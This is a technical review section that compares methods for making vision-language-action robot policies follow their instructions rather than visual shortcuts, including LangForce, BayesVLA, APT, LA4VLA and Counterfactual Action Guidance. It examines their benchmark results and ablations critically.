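The ablations are better evidence, because Lian and colleagues ran them in their own set-up. Replacing the full set of features with 64 queries added 2.3 points to the published baseline, which could be due to chance. Average success was only 49.7% with 16 queries, and was the same with 128 as with 64. Adding R to the queries raised success by 5.8 points without the image-only action loss and by 5.2 points with it. Each average has a sampling error of about one point, so sampling error alone doesn't explain these gains. However, each version seems to come from a single training run, and Lian and colleagues chose the weights that did best on these same tasks. Raising the weight of R from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered success to 61.6%, about the same as without R.

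The image-only action loss also helps, adding 3.8 points when the queries are used without R and 3.2 points when they are used with it. Lian and colleagues suggest that the image-only branch absorbs the dataset's biases, so the full branch can focus on language. But both branches train the same action head, which the robot uses at run time, so any behavior the head learns from the image-only loss stays in the policy.

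Lian and colleagues added the version in the second row, which appears in the paper's appendix, to check whether keeping the model's language ability would be enough. It gained only 1.7 points. They argue that predicting the instruction from the image can strengthen the vision shortcut, but R trains the network towards the same prediction. The second row has no queries, so its instruction prediction cannot shape the features that LangForce gives to the action head. This difference could explain why R helps more, but it would suggest that R improves the visual features rather than the link between instruction and action.

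Another test in the appendix measures how uncertain each model is about the instruction after seeing only the image. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the average error was 8.51 nats per token for QwenGR00T and 9.47 for LangForce. Lian and colleagues interpret the higher error as uncertainty that the policy needs to rely on the instruction. But if the suite's ten tasks are equally likely, the uncertainty about the whole instruction is only 2.3 nats, which is well under one nat per token. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give about 11.9 nats per token. Both models therefore predict the instruction very poorly in this test, and LangForce's higher error is not evidence that it has the right amount of uncertainty.

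R trains the network to predict instructions from images, but the network may have learned to do this only when the queries come before the instruction, which could explain the higher error. That would also fit the paper's examples of conversation after robot training. QwenGR00T produced gibberish, and the version in the second row answered a question about large language models with a command to pick up broccoli. LangForce still answered written questions fluently, though not always correctly. Lian and colleagues attribute this fluency to the role of language in choosing actions, but LangForce would also stay fluent if it had learned to produce robot commands only in response to the queries.

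The SimplerEnv results do not show whether the policy follows its instruction better, because each task has its own objects and only one instruction. The vision-only policy fails almost completely there, which shows that policies trained on these data need an instruction, but not that QwenGR00T was misreading its instructions. The largest gain, 25 points on the eggplant task, could come from choosing the eggplant more often or from grasping it more reliably, and the paper reports no grounding rate that would distinguish the two.

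### RoboCasa and LIBERO

On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, with 50 trials each, LangForce succeeded 52.6% of the time and QwenGR00T 47.8%. Lian and colleagues report particularly large gains on tasks where the vision-only policy does badly. In their example, moving an object from a placemat to a bowl, the vision-only policy scored 32%, QwenGR00T 44% and LangForce 62%. But the vision-only policy did even worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, scoring 26%, and on that task LangForce's 54% was below QwenGR00T's 60%.

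The averages for groups of tasks show that LangForce's gains do not follow the need for an instruction.

| RoboCasa tasks | Vision-only policy | QwenGR00T | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away and close the door or drawer | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Move an object from a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Move an object from a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Move an object from a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
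| Move an object from a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| All 24 tasks | 44.7% | 47.8% | 52.6% |

The instruction helped QwenGR00T most on the plate tasks, where QwenGR00T beat the vision-only policy by 16.5 points, but LangForce did not improve on QwenGR00T there. On the tray tasks, the vision-only policy beat QwenGR00T, yet LangForce improved on QwenGR00T by eight points. Chance may exaggerate this contrast, because an unusually high QwenGR00T score makes the instruction look more useful and LangForce's gain look smaller. Even so, if LangForce worked mainly by making the policy use its instruction, it should have gained most where the instruction matters most. Among these groups, only the placemat tasks fit that expectation reasonably well.

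LIBERO's Goal suite is the only simulated test in the paper that clearly gives different instructions in the same scene. LangForce raised success there from QwenGR00T's 97.4% to 99.4% (487 to 497 of 500 trials), but QwenGR00T could already tell the ten tasks apart, so there was little left to improve. The gain was larger on the Long suite, from 92.0% to 95.2%, although the scene there largely reveals the task, which also suggests better manipulation. The Goal suite tests only instructions from the training data, and Jiang and colleagues' policy could handle such instructions when given a task number instead of text.

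### Tests on a real robot

In the first real-robot experiment, Lian and colleagues recorded a robot arm putting blocks in a box, with 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow blocks. Blocks of several colours were in view during recording, so the scene alone did not determine which one to pick up. In the test, the robot had to pick up one, two or three blocks in turn, sometimes including a red block, which no demonstration had used.

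| Test | QwenGR00T | π0.5 | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, familiar colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Two blocks, familiar colours | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Three blocks, familiar colours | 9 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| One block, including the new colour | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Two blocks, including the new colour | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

LangForce did better than QwenGR00T throughout, but only about as well as π0.5, which has no such loss. The red-block result is the most relevant to goal binding, because the robot could not have memorized a motion for "red" from its demonstrations. But the robot failed in 21 of 30 trials with a single red block. The task was also to put every block in the box, so a policy could succeed by reaching for any block, without knowing what "red" meant.

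A second experiment used four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations of each in the same scene. Lian and colleagues trained QwenGR00T and LangForce in the same way and ran 30 trials per vegetable. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and QwenGR00T in 71, a difference of nearly four standard errors. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the complete method improves a policy, and the experiment comes close to changing only the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. But Lian and colleagues counted only completed tasks, so the 26 extra successes could come from reaching for the right vegetable more often or from grasping it more reliably. Only the first would show that LangForce made the policy more sensitive to its instruction.

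## Learning the visual and the language part in separate stages (BayesVLA, APT and LA4VLA)

LangForce trains its image-only branch and its full branch at the same time, whereas BayesVLA, APT and LA4VLA train the visual and language parts one after the other. Their premise is that a policy that learns from images and instructions together will rely more on the images, so each method first trains part of the policy without one of the two inputs. BayesVLA and APT start with vision and add language later, and LA4VLA does the reverse. All three use existing robot recordings and, unlike CAST, don't need new actions for a recorded scene.

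### A visual prior and a language likelihood (BayesVLA)

Xu and colleagues, who derived the bound on a vision-only policy's loss, also developed BayesVLA. It uses the same form of Bayes' rule as LangForce, with a visual prior p(a | v) and a likelihood p(l | v, a). The prior covers actions that make sense in the scene, such as grasping any of the objects, and the likelihood favours those that fit the instruction. BayesVLA learns the prior first, without instructions, and has separate models for reaching an object and for moving it after contact.

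Before contact, the prior is AnyGrasp, an existing model that proposes grasps for the objects in view. The likelihood is a small network that compares these proposals with CLIP's features for the image and the instruction, giving more weight to image patches that match the instruction. The network is trained to prefer grasps that fit the instruction, while AnyGrasp and CLIP stay frozen. At run time, the network selects one of AnyGrasp's proposals, and a motion planner moves the arm there.

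No comparable pretrained model exists for movements after contact, so Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images alone to turn random noise into a trajectory. They then froze most of it, inserted new layers that process the instruction, and trained only these layers and the part that outputs the action. They used a different half of the data for each stage so that the model could not repeat in the second what it had memorized in the first.

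At run time, the adapted network generates a trajectory directly, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Xu and colleagues also tried a version closer to Bayes' rule, in which a classifier estimated whether a trajectory matched the instruction and guided the diffusion model. This version scored 0% on every pick-and-place test because the classifier failed outside its training data.

The argument for training in this order is that once the visual prior has reached its lowest possible loss, only the instruction can reduce the loss further. In the earlier example with 95 stove and five drawer demonstrations, the prior learns to choose the stove 95% of the time, and only a network that uses the instruction can remove the remaining 0.29 bits of loss. Training in stages doesn't increase the loss that the instruction can remove, but it means the policy doesn't have to learn to use the instruction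 while it is still learning from images.

### How much staging adds to BayesVLA

Xu and colleagues tested BayesVLA in a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with 10,000 demonstrations across 500 scenes. Each test scene contained four objects, and the instruction named one of them and a container.

| Policy | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen container | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
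| π0 | 26% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 38% | 40% | 32% |
| BayesVLA | 84% | 56% | 60% | 46% |

BayesVLA's advantage over π0.5 disappeared in a later paper from the same group, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *APT* reports 84%, 70%, 86% and 50% for π0.5 on this benchmark, which equals or beats BayesVLA on all four tests. π0.5 probably scored higher than in the earlier paper because it was fine-tuned better.

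The ablations compare versions of BayesVLA with each other, so they don't depend on that baseline. Without the split at contact, and therefore without AnyGrasp, BayesVLA performed slightly worse than π0.5 had in the original comparison. When Xu and colleagues also removed the two training stages, it performed slightly worse than π0. Training in two stages therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the gain, and the pretrained grasping model for much of the rest.

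Another ablation found a smaller effect. For movements after contact, Xu and colleagues replaced staging with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the instruction's effect at run time. The success rate fell from 60% to 48% with an unseen container and from 56% to 52% with unseen objects, and did not change in the other two tests. All the reported rates are even numbers, which would fit 50 trials per test. If so, the 12-point drop is six trials and could be due to chance.

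### Pretraining the action expert (APT)

APT, short for action expert pretraining, applies the same idea to VLAs with an action expert, a separate network like LangForce's action head. Unlike the vision-language model, the expert starts robot training from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that the expert first learns to predict actions from visual features because each recording has only one instruction. The training signal also passes through the expert into the vision-language model, where it strengthens the features the expert is using and can damage the model's language ability.

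*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stops that signal before it reaches the vision-language model. This protects the model, but the expert can still learn a vision shortcut. APT instead teaches the expert some movement skills before it receives any language. The remaining errors should then be more about which movement the instruction requires.

In the first stage, APT trains ten attention layers of the expert on images and actions, with the vision-language model frozen. It hides the instruction from the expert and keeps information about it out of the image features. In the second stage, it inserts a new layer after each of the ten, shows the expert the instruction and trains all 20 layers together. APT therefore keeps training its prior in this stage, whereas BayesVLA keeps its own frozen.

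Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without staging, which allows a direct comparison on the pick-and-place benchmark. Insulated versions block the training signal from the expert to the vision-language model.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen container | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, whole model | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
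| One stage, insulated | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, insulated | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Two stages, whole model | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

When the whole model was trained, training it in stages raised success by 24 to 28 percentage points on the three tests that included something unseen. Insulation without staging did not help overall. These results are the clearest evidence that staging itself improves a policy, but each stage ran for 100,000 steps, so the staged versions may also have had more training in total.

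Xu and colleagues also measured how often a policy followed the instruction, whether or not it completed the task. With seen objects, APT and π0.5 both followed the instruction in 98% of trials, so APT's higher success there came from better execution. With unseen objects and surroundings, APT followed it in 82% of trials and π0.5 in 62%. Xu and colleagues do not report this measure for the one-stage versions of APT, so these results do not show how much training in stages helped APT choose the right target.

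A scene with four cans compares the two policies more directly. When told to move any can to the bowl, the one-stage policy took the red can 61% of the time and the black can 36%, while the two-stage policy sometimes took each of the four. But when the instruction named a can, both policies took that can more often, so the one-stage policy was not ignoring language here.

### New instructions and moved objects

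APT's tests on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, resemble two of the tests from the first section. One changes the object named in the instruction but keeps the scene, and the other swaps objects but keeps the instruction. The table shows the average success over the four suites.

| Policy | New instruction, same scene | Same instruction, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
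| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT, vision-language model not fine-tuned | 18% | 20% |
| APT, whole model | 28% | 27% |

LangForce's result with new instructions is better evidence of instruction sensitivity than its own paper provides, but the policy copes poorly when objects move. APT does best on average in both tests, which is some evidence of goal binding. But most of its advantage comes from the Spatial suite, where it scored 62% on both tests, compared with 10% to 24% on the other three suites. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training in stages, because the policies use different vision-language models and pretraining data. APT's data include 244,000 synthetic pick-and-place recordings with more than 3,000 objects.

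On a real robot, APT succeeded in 90 of 110 ordinary pick-and-place trials and π0.5 in 63. When other objects surrounded the target, APT succeeded in 60 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 43. The difference was largest when one prompt described two tasks, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then putting a pepper on a plate. APT completed both tasks in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 in none. Xu and colleagues classified all 20 of π0.5's failures as language errors, such as putting both objects in the box.

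### Learning to act without images (LA4VLA)

*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes the image, rather than the instruction, from the first stage. Lin, Du and colleagues first tested how an ordinary VLA responds when the image and the instruction disagree. They trained a policy with about one billion parameters on short movements in a single direction, then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed, with 100 cases per condition.

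| Image | Movement towards the instructed side | Average cosine similarity to the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| Unrelated image from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| Image from an opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

Chance would give 50% and a similarity of about zero. The poor result without an image could be due to the policy never having seen such an input in training. The result with the conflicting image is more informative, because the arm moved to the wrong side more often than to the right one. But that image also contradicted the robot's state, and the near-zero similarity suggests confusion as well as a vision shortcut.

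To build the pretraining data, Lin and colleagues divided 9,560 recordings from DROID, a large dataset of real-robot demonstrations, into short movements. A vision-language model proposed the boundaries and an instruction for each movement, and people checked the results. This left 33,116 segments, whose instructions described the type and direction of movement without naming objects or describing their appearance. In the first stage, the policy learns to predict the movement from the instruction and the robot's state, without images. It receives images when it is fine-tuned on its final tasks.

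Lin and colleagues compared pretraining without images to pretraining on the same segments with images. They also tried pretraining first without images and then with them, and mixing the two in a single stage.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulation) | LIBERO | Three real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
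| Without images, then with them | 86.8% | 96.3% | not reported |
| Mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

Comparing pretraining with and without images isolates the effect of removing them. The difference is small in simulation but large on the real robot, at 49 successes in 60 trials versus 29. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions or place a drink in a named grid cell. Each task started from the same scene whatever the target, so only the instruction specified where to go.

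These tasks suit the pretraining well, because reaching a fixed button or grid cell mostly requires moving in the right direction. A policy could succeed by memorizing a motion for each instruction. Lin and colleagues did not test instructions outside the fine-tuning tasks. The pretraining also could not teach the policy which object a name refers to.

When the direction test was repeated after image-free pretraining, the policy moved towards the instructed side in 99% of cases, and in 95% when the robot's state came from an opposite movement. But this was before fine-tuning and with the image still hidden, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would still follow the instruction over a conflicting image once it had learned to use images.

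### Bringing the two inputs back together

*Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that image-free pretraining is not enough because the policy can learn visual shortcuts as soon as images return. Its method also pretrains without images, but later routes all visual information through 100 learned tokens, which must predict the gripper's position and orientation at the end of the action chunk. The method raised average success on LIBERO-Plus by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points across four models. LIBERO-Plus changes the scene and wording but not the task, so these gains show that the policies are more robust, but not that they are better at choosing between tasks.

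Separate stages could also damage a policy's ability to combine the two inputs. *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "pick up the cup that is the same color as the plate". The policy needs both the image and the instruction to identify the cup, so pretraining with only one of them cannot teach it to compare the colors.

They built a small mathematical model in which such pretraining does lasting harm. The correct action is the product of a visual cue and a language cue, each equal to +1 or −1. The parameter that opens the pathway for multiplying the cues also adds a constant to the output. Training with either cue missing lowers this parameter to remove the constant, which can close the pathway. Later training with both cues then cannot reopen it. The result depends on the parameter having both roles, so it shows that this damage is possible but not that it happens in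 real policies.

SCAP instead hides a random 30% of the image and instruction tokens during the first stage. This table compares that method with vision-first training and with training on full inputs throughout.

| First stage | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| Images without instructions | 50.2% | 47.4% |
| Random parts of both | 56.5% | 58.6% |

Vision-first training helped on RoboTwin but made almost no difference on RoboCasa. Lian and colleagues found that a vision-only policy nearly matched the full policy on what appear to be the same RoboCasa tasks, so better use of language could add little there. For the same reason, SCAP's 11.6-point gain on RoboCasa is weak evidence that it follows instructions better.

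APT's new layers may reduce the risk of damage, because they learn with both inputs from the start. When Xu and colleagues pretrained all the layers on vision and added none in the second stage, average success on the pick-and-place benchmark was 66%, compared with 57% for the insulated one-stage version and 81% for the insulated version with ten new layers. So APT's gain seems to depend on adding new layers when language is introduced, as well as on learning vision first.

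### When every scene has only one task

If each scene in the data has only one task, the visual prior can predict that task perfectly, so the second stage gets no training signal for using the instruction. Xu and colleagues measured how close their datasets come to this by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a random frame. The remaining uncertainty was about 10⁻⁹ nats for LIBERO and 0.072 nats for their pick-and-place data, where 75 equally likely instructions would give 4.3 nats. The pick-and-place value is also low, probably because many frames show the arm already on its way to the target.

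Objects shared across scenes can still help a policy learn to use the instruction. Suppose two kitchens each contain a mug and a bowl, but every demonstration in the first takes the mug and every one in the second takes the bowl. The full image reveals the kitchen and therefore the task, so the instruction adds no information. If the visual features f(v) leave out the background, they no longer reveal the kitchen, and the instruction adds one bit. A policy could then learn to take the named object, which might also work for the bowl in the first kitchen.

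The BayesVLA paper appears to rule this out, because it states that

I(a; l | f(v)) ≤ I(a; l | v).

In the kitchen example, however, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. The inequality does hold if f(v) keeps everything in the image that helps predict the action. Training a visual stage on these demonstrations encourages it to keep all of this information, including the background that reveals the task. The instruction then adds less information as the visual stage fits the data better. AnyGrasp avoids this problem because it learned to grasp objects in general instead of learning each scene's usual task. LA4VLA avoids it during pretraining by removing the image, but the problem can return during fine-tuning.

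On the LIBERO Object suite, when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. The robot data never included two tasks in the same scene, so the 9-point gain probably came from what CLIP had learned about words in pretraining, from AnyGrasp's proposals, or from objects that were the target in one scene and present but not the target in another. Further pretraining on DROID and simulated data, including the pick-and-place recordings, left the rate at 10%.

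## Amplifying the instruction's effect at run time (Counterfactual Action Guidance)

BayesVLA and APT train a vision-only policy first and then add language to it. Counterfactual Action Guidance uses a vision-only prediction at run time instead. The robot predicts an action twice from the same image, once with the instruction and once without, and then exaggerates the difference. If the instruction shifts the arm slightly towards the named object, guidance shifts it further. Guidance doesn't change the policy's weights, so developers can add it to a policy they have already trained.

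### From probabilities to a linear formula

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ACG*, write it for a robot policy as

π_guided(a | v, l) ∝ π(a | v, l) · [ π(a | v, l) / π(a | v) ]^λ,

where π(a | v) is the vision-only prediction and λ sets the strength. The ratio is above 1 for actions that the instruction makes more likely and below 1 for actions that it makes less likely. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form,

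π_guided(a | v, l) ∝ p(a | v) · p(l | v, a)^(1 + λ),

so guidance gives extra weight to how well an action explains the instruction.

Suppose a robot is instructed to put a bowl in the drawer, but its policy chooses the drawer 30% of the time and the stove 70%. Without the instruction, it would choose the drawer 5% of the time and the stove 95%. The ratio of the probability with the instruction to the probability without it is 6 for the drawer and about 0.74 for the stove. Guidance with λ = 0.5 raises the probability of choosing the drawer from 30% to 55%, and λ = 2 raises it to 97%.

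Taking logarithms makes the formula linear. For a policy that gives each possible action a score s, the guided score is

s_guided = (1 + λ) · s(v, l) − λ · s(v) = s(v) + ω · [ s(v, l) − s(v) ], with ω = 1 + λ.

The instruction has no effect at ω = 0, the policy behaves as usual at ω = 1, and guidance amplifies the instruction's effect when ω is above 1. Some papers report λ and others report ω; a λ of 0.5 is the same setting as an ω of 1.5. Flow-matching policies can apply the formula to their velocity, the direction in which they move a noisy action chunk at each step of generation.

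*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* justifies the linear form by assuming that an action's score is the sum of a visual term and a language term. Subtracting the vision-only score then leaves only the language term. This assumption is too simple for manipulation, because "pick up the cup" requires a different movement depending on where the cup is. In a real network, the difference between the predictions with and without the instruction also depends on how the network combines the words with the image, so guidance amplifies any mistakes the network makes in combining them.

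### Guidance in earlier robot policies

In *GATS*, Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) connected frozen language and vision models to an action model trained from scratch. They hid the instruction in 2% of training examples so that one network learned to predict actions both with and without it, and set λ to 0.5 at run time. They tested three agents for 500 episodes each on Language-Table, where a simulated arm pushes eight blocks around a table.

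| Agent | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | 83.2% | 89.0% |
| Video model | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| Video model fine-tuned on Language-Table | 75.0% | 75.6% |

Żołna and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but only the first, at about 2.7 standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would produce. The success rates also don't show whether the arm chose the right block more often or pushed it more accurately.

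The *ACG* experiments show why that distinction matters. Guidance over language raised the average success rate of GR00T N1, an earlier version of NVIDIA's VLA, from 38.8% to 42.5% across two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks. The largest gain, from 43.6% to 50.0%, came on a task of moving strawberries. Park and colleagues had trained the policy on that task alone, so there was no other task to confuse it with. Their own method, which steers the policy away from jerky movements and leaves the instruction unchanged, raised the average to 53.6%. So guidance can raise success just by making the arm move better. They also warn that guidance over language is often unstable in VLAs, because small changes in wording can alter the action considerably.

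Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, addresses one source of instability. Its policy learns the vision-only prediction from training examples in which a learned null token replaces the instruction. At run time, a large ω can make the guided velocity too large and the robot's movements too aggressive. A rescaling step therefore restores the original size:

v_rescaled = v_guided · ‖v_cond‖ / ‖v_guided‖,

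where v_cond is the velocity predicted with the instruction. Guidance can then change the direction of the velocity but not its length. Even with this step, the best scale varied between tasks, and some tasks went best with guidance switched off. The main results combine guidance with new training data and faster motion, so they don't show how much guidance contributed.

### How Counterfactual Action Guidance works

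Fang and colleagues designed Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) specifically to counter the vision shortcut. It applies the linear formula to finished action chunks:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω · (a_cond − a_uncond),

where a_cond is the chunk predicted with the instruction and a_uncond the chunk predicted without it. The training-free version obtains a_uncond by removing the instruction from the policy's input. The other version obtains it from a separate vision-only model, which Fang and colleagues fine-tune on the same recordings without their instructions.

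Suppose an action is a single number, with the scene's usual object at −1 and the object named in the instruction at +1. The vision-only prediction is −1.

| Prediction with the instruction | ω = 1.5 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the instruction has some effect) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 (the instruction has no effect) | −1 | −1 |
| +1 (the policy already follows the instruction) | 2 | 5 |

In the first row, ω = 1.5 moves the arm towards the correct side but leaves it between the objects, while ω = 3 overshoots. Only ω = 2.5 would reach the target exactly. A robot replans from new images, so a partial correction may still bring the named object within reach. When the two predictions are equal, guidance leaves the action unchanged. This is harmless if the instruction names the usual object, but it means guidance can't correct a policy that is ignoring a request for the other one. The last row shows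 that guidance can also make a correct action wrong.

CAG adjusts finished action chunks, which has a different effect from adjusting their probabilities. π0.5 can produce different chunks for the same input, depending on its starting noise. If 70% of its samples head for −1 and 30% for +1, and the vision-only prediction is −1, CAG with ω = 1.5 leaves the 70% unchanged and moves the 30% to +2. Guidance on probabilities would instead make +1 more frequent. Fang and colleagues call CAG a heuristic and apply it to finished chunks so that it also works with OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts one fixed chunk for each input.

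### Results on LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks in four suites, with counterfactual instructions for LIBERO's existing scenes. CF-Spatial targets objects that were only part of the background in training, CF-Object names a different object, and CF-Long requires several steps with new targets. CF-OOD adds objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times with officially released policies, with ω set to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

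The table gives averages over the four suites. "Usual object" means the gripper touched the object from the scene's training task. The gripper can touch both this object and the named object in the same trial.

| Policy | Guidance | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Faithful success | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Training-free | 40.5% | 59.8% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
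| π0.5 | Vision-only model | 46.3% | 52.2% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | None | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Training-free | 31.9% | 59.3% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Vision-only model | 37.3% | 52.0% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Training-free | 5.8% | 81.9% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-only model | 11.3% | 65.4% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

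Guidance with the separate vision-only model raised π0.5's grounding rate by 15.5 percentage points and its faithful success rate by 8.5 points. This is direct evidence that guidance made π0.5 more sensitive to instructions, because the scenes were the same as in training and only the instructions differed. Guidance also didn't seem to make π0.5 worse at handling the named object. The ratio of trials in which it completed the instructed task to trials in which it touched the object was about 43% without guidance and about 47% with it.

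A lack of manipulation skill does not explain all the remaining failures. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes, π0.5's grounding rate rose from 39.3% to 68.5% and its success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%. With the usual object still present, CAG reached 50.7% and 31.6%. Its grounding gain was roughly two fifths of the gain from removing the object, and its success gain was roughly a quarter.

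### Fewer wrong tasks, but more failures

Biased success fell much more than faithful success rose. For π0.5, biased success fell by 24.7 points, while faithful success rose by 8.5. Assuming no trial completed both tasks, the share that completed neither rose from 26% to 42% for π0.5 and from 21% to 57% for OpenVLA-OFT. On CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the usual task in 97.6% of trials without guidance and 57.0% with it, but never completed the instructed task with or without guidance.

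A fall in biased success is weak evidence that a policy follows its instruction, because any disturbance large enough to spoil a grasp would produce the same fall. With training-free guidance, π0 completed the usual task 17.4 points less often, but it touched the usual object only 3.7 points less often and completed the instructed task no more often. In most of the trials that account for the 17.4-point drop, the arm probably still reached for the usual object but failed to finish the usual task. This failure may be preferable if completing the wrong task would be dangerous, but an arm that stops halfway may drop what it is holding.

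The separate vision-only model may add to the disturbance. Because the two networks were trained separately, its predictions can differ from the policy's for reasons unrelated to language, and an ω of 3 multiplies these differences along with the effect of the instruction. The training-free version uses the same network for both predictions, and OpenVLA-OFT's biased success fell only from 78.6% to 76.3% with it. Guiding the policy with a second network that also receives the instruction would show how much of the larger fall with the vision-only model comes from unrelated differences.

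OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in most ordinary LIBERO trials even without instructions, so its two predictions may often be almost the same. Fang and colleagues found that it needed a larger ω than π0.5, and that too large an ω made both policies less accurate. They chose the values of ω that gave the best manipulation performance. If they chose them using the tasks in the table, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

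On X-VLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters, training-free guidance raised faithful success from 13.8% to 19.5%, but it also raised biased success from 39.3% to 42.6%. Guidance with a separately trained vision-only model lowered biased success to 31.1% but raised faithful success only to 17.1%, so training a separate model is not always the better choice.

### Training with hidden instructions

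Image generators usually learn their unconditioned prediction by training with some captions hidden, and GATS and Habilis-β do the same with instructions. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way and used the resulting policy for both the conditioned and unconditioned predictions. It performed far worse than the original policy without guidance.

| Source of the two predictions | CF-Spatial: faithful | CF-Spatial: biased | CF-Long: faithful | CF-Long: biased |
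|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no guidance | 24.4% | 56.9% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
| One policy trained with hidden instructions | 3.7% | 86.5% | 2.7% | 71.3% |
| Original policy for both | 27.3% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Original policy and a vision-only model | 31.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |

A likely reason is that each example with a hidden instruction trains the policy to work out the task from the image. This is easy in most LIBERO scenes, and the same weights then produce the action when the instruction is present. The predictions with and without the instruction become nearly equal, so guidance has little difference to amplify. A separate model avoids this problem because its training doesn't affect the policy. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights for that model worked nearly as well as fine-tuning all of them, with 27.7% faithful success on CF-Spatial and 26.4% on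 CF-Long.

The comparison may exaggerate the damage because Fang and colleagues took the original policy from its official release but trained the one with hidden instructions themselves. To isolate the effect of hiding instructions, they would need a third policy trained the same way with every instruction visible.

Several differences could explain why GATS benefited from hidden instructions. Only one example in 50 had its instruction hidden, and the language model stayed frozen. Language-Table also shows the same eight blocks for many tasks, so the image alone usually doesn't reveal the task (H(l | v) is high). Hiding the instruction therefore can't teach the network to infer the task from the scene.

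Habilis-β starts from play data without instructions, so its vision-only prediction can draw on many behaviours, not just a scene's usual task. Tommoro Robotics still says a strong instruction-free prediction is hard to learn with the amount of robot data available. Each of the three simulated tasks has its own objects, and Tommoro reports no tests with counterfactual instructions in those scenes, so the policy could have become less sensitive to its instruction without affecting the scores. Training one policy on both kinds of data with several masking rates could test whether scene variety determines if masking instructions does harm.

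### Real-robot results

For the real-robot tests, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of π0.5 already trained on DROID. Each scene had one usual task with 20 demonstrations and two other tasks with one demonstration each, except in the last scene, where the cube and basketball tasks had none. They randomized the objects' positions, ran ten trials per instruction and used a separate vision-only model for guidance. Each table entry combines the two less familiar instructions in a scene, for a total of 20 trials.

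| Less familiar instructions | Went for the right target: π0.5 | With CAG | Completed the task: π0.5 | With CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Sprite or the Fanta | 19 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Pick up the mustard or the Pringles | 14 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Pick up the left or the right cup | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Pick up the can on the plate or in the bowl | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Put the cup on the plate or in the basket | 17 | 19 | 4 | 13 |
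| Pick up the cube or the basketball | 13 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Total, out of 120 | 81 | 96 | 46 | 73 |

With guidance, success on these rarer instructions rose from 38% to 61%, a gain of about 3.6 standard errors. Fang and colleagues report a smaller average gain of 17.2 points because they include the usual tasks, on which success rose slightly, from 48 to 52 of 60 trials.

With CAG, the robot completed 27 more tasks, but it went for the right target in only 15 more trials. The rest of the gain came from completing the task more often after choosing correctly. In the basket task, π0.5 went for the basket in all ten trials but succeeded in only two. With CAG, it went for the basket in nine trials and succeeded in six. Guidance acts throughout the task, so it may have corrected later movements, but we can't tell from the trial counts why those movements improved.

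Even with guidance, π0.5 scored lowest when it had to choose among three identical white cups in a row, identifying the right one by its position relative to the others. It had learned to take the middle cup. When told to pick up the left one, it went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials without CAG and seven of ten with it.

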